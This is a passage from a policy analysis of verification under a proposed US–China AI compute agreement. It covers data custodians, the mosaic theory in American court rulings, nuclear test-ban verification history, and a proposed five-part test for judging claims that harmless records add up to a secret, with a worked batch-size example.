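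The main argument for a compartmented body is that it limits exposure. If each government had its own copy, the body's query logs and deletion dates would not apply to those copies, and there would be three complete sets of records, one with the body and one with each government. If each set had a 5% chance of theft a year, the chance that a thief got a complete set would be 14%, compared with 1 in 8,000 for a single set divided among three offices. The larger exposure, which these figures don't count, is that each government would receive its rival's records without stealing them.

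Unfiltered sharing also conflicts with other parts of the draft. The technical body must protect state and commercial secrets, and it must keep whistleblowers' identities secret unless disclosure is strictly necessary. Challenge inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. If a Chinese engineer reported a hidden data centre, a body that withheld nothing would have to send the report to Beijing. Intelligence services would face the same problem with any tip that could identify a source. Scher and colleagues cite the rule that nobody passes on shared intelligence without the supplying agency's permission as a model for protecting secrets in research checks. A body that passed on everything would break that rule. The parties would need to write exceptions into the sharing clause, and each exception would make the two governments' independent checks less complete.

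The parties can set different rules for different records. Both governments can probably already estimate the chip counts at each other's large sites, so sharing those counts from the register would add little exposure and would let each check the other's total. Satellites can't reveal utilisation or training code, so for those it would be better for the body to share a finding instead of the records. If a government doubted a finding, its analysts could study the records on the body's premises without taking copies, much as IAEA inspectors examine sensitive designs on a state's premises. The analysts would remember some of what they read, but far less than a complete copy contains.

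### What no rule can prevent

Custodians can collude. If the inventory office and the power office pool their files in private, the query log will not record it. Choosing custodians from rival countries makes collusion less likely, but it also makes each custodian more likely to report to its home government.

Punishing someone for stealing data doesn't undo the theft, and a careful thief may go undetected. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and their duty not to disclose secrets continues after their employment ends. In serious cases, the organisation can lift a staff member's legal immunity. But it accepts no liability for breaches by its staff, so a company that lost a trade secret through an inspector could not hold the organisation responsible.

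The hardest case is a national intelligence service that combines verification data with its own. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may use the information they receive from the OPCW only in connection with their rights and duties under the convention, and they must explain on request how they handle it. But nobody can confirm from such an explanation what an intelligence analyst did with a file. A government with good satellites can also estimate for itself some of the data that the custodians keep apart. If it can already estimate a site's chip count, it needs only the power office's files to have both the chip count and the power data. Separate custodians therefore protect much better against a rival company or a small state than against a major power.

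## Judging a claim that harmless data add up to a secret

A rival's intelligence service might combine any verification record with something it already holds, so a prover always has an argument for refusing to hand one over. The argument is sometimes right, but a state that is breaking the agreement can use it too, and a verifier who doesn't know the secret can't easily tell whether the refusal is justified. Jaffer (2010) points out in *The Mosaic Theory* that the mosaic effect itself is uncontroversial, and that the controversy is over governments using it to justify withholding information. American courts have judged such claims since the 1970s. Some of the claims in their rulings are usefully specific, but the rulings also include a standard of proof that two rival states could not adopt.

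### What American courts required

Twenty-seven people and groups who had opposed the Vietnam War sued intelligence officials and three communications companies in *Halkin v. Helms*, which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 1978. They alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted their international messages without warrants. Their case depended on the government admitting or denying that it had the messages. The government refused to do either, citing the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep military and diplomatic secrets out of court.

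The plaintiffs argued that a bare yes or no would reveal nothing about the NSA's methods. The court called this naive, explaining that a foreign government might have exchanged messages with several of the plaintiffs. If that government learned which plaintiffs' messages the NSA had obtained and which it had missed, it could start to work out which circuits the agency monitored.

The government had to show only a "reasonable danger" that an answer would expose such secrets, and the court gave the government's judgement the "utmost deference". The judges read secret affidavits before they agreed, but the plaintiffs' lawyers could not see them.

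The ruling was weakest on the baseline, meaning what the public already knew. One of the two NSA programmes at issue, SHAMROCK, had copied nearly all telegrams entering or leaving the United States, and congressional committees had already published a great deal about it. The trial judge had therefore ordered the government to answer questions about those telegrams, but the appeals court reversed the order. Judge Bazelon, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, objected that his colleagues had taken the affidavits at face value and disregarded what was already public. He had also read the secret affidavits, which strengthened his objection.

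The same court decided *Halperin v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1980) two years later. Morton Halperin had requested the CIA's legal bills and its fee agreements with private lawyers under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government records. The court allowed the CIA to withhold the documents. It held that if an agency's statements about national security contain "reasonable specificity of detail", judges should not inquire in detail into whether they agree with the agency.

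The U.S. Supreme Court accepted the mosaic argument in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The requesters wanted the names of the researchers and institutions that had worked on MKULTRA, a CIA programme that studied brainwashing and interrogation. The court held that the CIA's director could withhold the researchers' names because the researchers were intelligence sources. He could also withhold the institutions' names, because someone familiar with the project could often use them to work out who the researchers were. More generally, he could withhold "superficially innocuous information" that might help an observer identify a source.

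The inference in *Sims* is short and believable, but the court required little evidence that it would work. It held that the director's decisions deserved "great deference" because he knew "the whole picture" and judges did not. Justice Marshall agreed with the result but objected to how the court reached it. If the CIA had relied on FOIA's exemption for classified records, a judge would have had to decide independently whether disclosure could reasonably be expected to harm national security. But the CIA had declassified the researchers' names and declined to use that exemption.

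The rule for classified records is stricter, at least on paper. Section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items only if it reveals an association or relationship that the separate items do not, and that meets the ordinary standards for classification. Under those standards, an official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause, and must not classify anything if there is significant doubt about the need. Officials may not use classification to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

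The order was still in force in August 2026. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees classification, wrote in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the order defines the current rules.

Section 1.7(e) comes close to requiring synergy, since the official must identify something that only the combination reveals. But it doesn't mention the baseline, so an official can compare a compilation with its parts without considering what an adversary already knows from other sources.

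The Army made a reasonably specific compilation claim in a 1982 case. According to the Justice Department's *FOIA Update* (1982), it refused to release ratings of its major combat units because together they could show the country's overall military capability. The D.C. Circuit accepted affidavits that described both the information and the damage its release would cause. A state could make a similar argument for withholding the chip counts of all its data centres, because anyone could add them up to get the total.

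### The FBI's unpublished test

The FBI once tried to support the mosaic argument with an experiment. The 2019 ruling in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (FindLaw) begins with a 1982 article in which the FBI's director, William Webster, described a test called Operation Mosaic. The test used documents that the FBI had already released under FOIA, according to Gradecki's request for the records (*Operation Mosaic*, 2016). The FBI concluded that harmless-looking details could be combined to reveal an informant's identity or facts about an investigation.

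Gradecki also wrote that the FBI had never published the details or results, and the FBI replied that it had no relevant documents. Without the details and results, nobody outside the FBI can tell how many informants the testers tried to identify, how often they were wrong, or whether inside knowledge helped them. The Justice Department's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2018), a summary of a lower court's ruling, calls the operation a "research and public relations effort", which is another reason to want the results before relying on the conclusion.

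Ryan Shapiro, a researcher who has filed many FOIA requests, sued for the records. The lower court ruled for the FBI, but the D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in 2019. According to the Justice Department's summary, *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2019), an early search had listed certain files as relevant, and the FBI later said they were either irrelevant or destroyed. The court found that the FBI had not adequately explained how it reached that conclusion, which of the two explanations applied to some of the files, or how it knew the missing ones no longer existed. The ruling concerned the quality of the search, so it does not settle whether Operation Mosaic worked.

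Some independent evidence suggests that such inferences can succeed. Writers of Wrongs (2018), a crime-history website, reports that the historian Edmond Valin has identified important FBI informants from clues in declassified files. The site is a small hobbyist source and doesn't give a failure rate.

In a separate case, Shapiro and other requesters asked for the slips that FBI staff fill in when they search for files. FOIA allows the FBI to treat a few especially sensitive files as if the law didn't cover them, so a reply of "no records" can mean that no file exists or that the FBI is hiding one. A search slip could show which was true. The FBI couldn't deny having the slips, because its staff create them routinely. If it withheld only the slips that pointed to hidden files, each refusal would reveal that a file existed.

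The judge let the FBI withhold the search records for 42 requests that it had answered with "no records", according to Justia's *Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice*. The FBI had to show logically how releasing the search records might help people evade the law, a burden the judge called "modest", according to the Justice Department's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2017). Even so, the FBI named the secret, the records and how the records could reveal it. According to Lawfare, the ruling allows such withholding only case by case.

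### Why these claims are hard to disprove

In 2005 David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, published the first detailed study of the mosaic argument under FOIA. In his abstract, reproduced in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, he accepts that the theory is essentially valid but calls some of its uses "unfalsifiable". A government can claim that an unknown adversary might combine a record with unknown data in some unknown way. No evidence could disprove this claim, and a government could make it about almost any record.

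In a 2005 interview with WNYC, Pozen said that perhaps the worst use of the mosaic argument was to close certain deportation hearings after the September 2001 attacks. In *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, the court accepted the argument and let the government close a whole class of hearings without examining the risk in each one. Pozen also worried that agencies would turn to the argument when their other reasons for secrecy were weak.

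By then the government had lost only one FOIA case of this kind. In *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, a reporter had asked for summary statistics on search warrants that the FBI could carry out without immediately telling the target. The government argued that adversaries could adjust their behaviour if they knew how often the FBI used such warrants. The court examined this reasoning for itself, found it too weak and ordered the release.

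The government's single loss suggests that judges defer too much, but it doesn't prove that they give mosaic claims special treatment. Pozen acknowledged that the government wins most national security cases anyway. He proposed that judges respect plausible claims but reject those that describe no realistic threat.

The government replies that a judge can't see what an adversary already knows. A dull detail may be the last one a foreign analyst needs, and only people who follow that adversary closely could tell. The Justice Department's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004) lists many rulings that accept this reasoning. In one, a court deferred to an agency's view that a CIA budget figure would reveal too much about trends when combined with public information. Courts have also given little or no weight to outside experts, including a former ambassador who had written some of the disputed records.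 In *Sims*, the Supreme Court said that explaining why a record is sensitive may itself inform a foreign intelligence service.

The reply is right that nobody can judge a record by reading it alone, since the same record can be harmless to one observer and revealing to another. But the agency itself has only an estimate of what the adversary holds, and a judge can examine that estimate in private, as the judges in *Halkin* did with the affidavits. If the adversary already has the disputed record, withholding it protects nothing. The government therefore has good reason to keep its explanation secret, but it should still have to give one.

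### How untested fears can block an agreement

States in an AI agreement can't adopt the American standard, because the party making the claim is also the one under suspicion. Neither the United States nor China will give the other's judgement the "utmost deference".

The parties can't simply demand openness either because, as Coe and Vaynman argue, access that reassures one state also exposes the other. In the article described earlier, Daley adds that this conflict is worst when states can't check compliance from outside and inspectors must enter places that do both permitted and forbidden work. Missile silos are fairly easy to recognise from a distance, but a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of unrelated commercial secrets. A large AI data centre falls between these cases because it is visible from outside, but the same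 chips can serve customers, researchers and the armed forces.

The parties also have to decide how much checking is enough, and measurements can't settle that. Daley draws this point from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept rather than a seismological finding. The two sides never resolved this and other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

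Opponents of a full ban could also point to a real method of cheating, which was to explode a bomb in an underground cavity large enough to weaken its seismic signal. Estimates of how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the construction and the other traces a cheat would leave. Opponents could choose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest and argue that any remaining chance of it was unacceptable. A prover can use a mosaic claim similarly, by choosing the assumptions that make an observer look most capable and treating any possible inference as a reason to refuse disclosure.

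Daley's central argument is that these problems reinforce each other:

1. A state fears what a rival could infer from its data, so it provides less.
2. The rival is then less certain that the state is complying.
3. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the original fear.

Better AI can speed up the cycle because the same software that finds violations in a record can also find secrets in it. A more capable monitor could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

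The argument is plausible, but Daley supports it with historical parallels and doesn't document a case in which the whole cycle occurred. Better analysis can also reduce the fear in some cases. A better baseline makes redundant records less revealing, although it makes synergistic ones more revealing. Which effect is larger depends on the records, so the parties have to test particular claims instead of arguing about AI in general. Daley wants demands for new access to rest on tested evidence, and it would be fair to apply the same rule to refusals.

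### Separating compliance from the secret

Daley's main requirement for such an agreement is "filterability", which means that the parties can separate evidence of compliance from everything else the monitoring might reveal. The equipment and the institutions must keep the two apart, because a promise by inspectors to ignore what they don't need is not enough. The inspected state must also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

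The earlier notation for the secret (S), the release (R) and the baseline (B) can express the ideal, with C for whether the prover complied:

> I(S;R|B,C) = 0

An observer who already knows whether the prover complied learns nothing more about the secret from R. In practice, one can check this by imagining two compliant facilities that differ only in the secret. The measure passes if the verifier would receive the same thing from both.

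The sealed system described earlier reports only whether a training run stayed below the treaty's limit. It passes this check for batch size, because two runs with the same legal total but different batch sizes would produce the same report. A raw trace from a fast power meter fails, because it shows the rhythm of the training iterations, which usually depends on the batch size. The verifier needs that rhythm to detect hidden training, but a device that looked for it and reported only whether it found one would come much closer to the ideal.

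Daley considers it unproven that any system for monitoring advanced AI could meet this requirement against a hostile state, and expects every design to leak something. The parties will therefore have to ask how much information a measure would leak and whether that amount matters.

### Five demands for a mosaic claim

The court cases and the arms control arguments suggest a test. A prover that refuses a disclosure on mosaic grounds should have to do five things:

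1. Name the secret. "National security" and "our training methods" are too vague. The batch size of a particular run is specific enough, and so is the location of a military site. American officials already have to identify or describe the damage before they classify a record.
2. Name the pieces. The prover should list the records an observer would combine and say who could obtain all of them. The government skipped this step when it closed a whole class of deportation hearings.
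3. Show the inference. This means setting out the steps from the pieces to the secret, as the court did for the monitored circuits in *Halkin*. The prover could use a formula, or have a test team reconstruct the secret of an invented facility.
4. Show the gain over the baseline. The prover must estimate what the observer could infer without the disputed record, taking account of public sources and the rest of the package. Bazelon's objection about SHAMROCK was that the court had not done this.
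5. Show that no less revealing measure would do. To justify a complete refusal, the prover must show that the verifier could not get its answer from a verdict, a coarser reading or a later report.

Meeting the fifth demand requires the verifier's help, because only the verifier can say how much precision it needs and how soon. If the two sides find a less revealing measure that works, the claim justifies using that measure instead of abandoning the check. If they find none, the verifier may still need the data even if the claim is correct. Their governments must then decide whether to accept the exposure or weaker verification, which is the kind of political judgement Gallagher describes.

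The test makes it possible to refute a claim. A verifier can challenge a formula, produce a public estimate that makes the record redundant, or propose a different measure. A test team's failure to find the secret would not be enough to refute the claim.

The Supreme Court's worry that an explanation can itself reveal something still applies, but a prover can avoid much of that risk by demonstrating an inference with invented numbers, as in the worked training run, instead of its real batch size. Stating the baseline of what a rival already knows is harder, because the prover may not want the rival to learn which secrets it thinks the rival has. Public estimates such as Epoch AI's could serve as a minimum baseline, and a panel could hear the rest in private.

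Daley proposes a panel for the opposite problem, exaggerated claims about cheating, whose members would have security clearances or the trust of both sides. They would work from threat models agreed in advance, keep their methods secret, and publish their conclusions with a range of uncertainty. The same panel could judge mosaic claims, but it would not help if either side distrusted the members or the way they handled that side's secrets.

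The panel would also need a deadline. The American panel that hears classification appeals has more than 1,200 cases waiting, according to ISOO, and over half of them are there because agencies missed their own deadlines. Delay would help a cheating prover even more, since a site with 10,000 chips could reach the draft treaty's limit in about three days. The prover could give the verifier hashes of the disputed records while the panel deliberates, but this would only preserve the evidence. Urgent cases would therefore need a ruling within a day or two.

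Some provers will say that future AI may extract secrets from a record that looks harmless now. They can't show the inference, because nobody has made it yet. This concern applies to every record, so it supports the deletion dates and on-site storage described earlier, but not withholding the record altogether.

### A strong claim and a weak one

Suppose the site of the worked training run objects to two requests. The verifier already has the chip inventory, and it now wants raw power readings twice a second as well as a monthly electricity total. The prover responds as follows:

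| Demand | Objection to the fast power readings | Objection to the monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | The run's batch size | "Our training methods" |
| Pieces | The readings, the chip inventory and an outside estimate of the model's size | "Other data a rival may hold" |
| Inference | The batch-size formula, with the cadence taken from the readings | None |
| Gain over the baseline | About 1.2 bits | None stated |
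| Less revealing measure | A sealed meter that reports only whether it finds a training rhythm | None considered |

The panel can check the figure of 1.2 bits. Published batch sizes for large models run from about 8.4 million tokens, which Apertus used early in its training, to about 100 million. The inventory alone doesn't narrow this twelvefold range, because training steps usually take one to ten seconds, and an observer who knew the chip count but not the cadence would calculate a batch of anywhere from 3 million to 125 million tokens.

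The readings would show a cadence of 0.5 steps a second. With utilisation of 30% to 50% and a size estimate within a factor of 1.5, the formula gives 6.7 to 25 million tokens. The published range narrows this to 8.4 to 25 million, a threefold range. If the observer considers every doubling of the batch size equally likely, the gain is log₂(ln 12 ÷ ln 3), or about 1.2 bits. That would exceed the illustrative budget's average of one bit a year.

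The verifier might reply that the prover has assumed too capable an observer. If outsiders can estimate the model's size only to within a factor of 3.2, as in Li's 90% range, the readings add 0.4 bits. The prover might answer that another part of the agreement requires it to declare the number of active parameters, in which case the readings would add about 2.2 bits. The two sides would then be arguing about how well outsiders can estimate a model's size, which they can investigate.

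If the panel accepts the prover's figure, the claim justifies refusing the raw readings but not refusing any meter, because the prover has itself identified a less revealing one. But nobody has yet demonstrated a sealed meter of this kind at a working data centre. If an agreement started before one was ready, the readings might have to go to a custodian who can't see the inventory. This would offer little protection against a major power, so the governments would have to choose between accepting the exposure and settling for a weaker search for hidden training.

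The objection to the monthly total fails the first three demands as stated, though a fair panel might try to improve it before rejecting it. No improvement would help much for the batch size, because a monthly total doesn't contain the cadence. The total would reveal slightly more about the amount of training data. If computing rose in proportion to power, an observer who knew only the site's capacity and Epoch AI's range for typical use, 60% to 80%, could estimate the training tokens to within a fivefold range. An exact electricity total would narrow this to the 3.75-fold range calculated earlier, a gain of about 0.3 bits. The prover could reduce that gain by rounding the total to the nearest 10%, which would probably still be precise enough for a rough comparison with the declared work.

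The same monthly total could support a much stronger claim about a different secret. If a small military data centre doesn't appear on any public list, its electricity record would reveal that it exists. But if the chip inventory already lists the site, the electricity record reveals nothing new about its existence, and the prover should object to the inventory instead.
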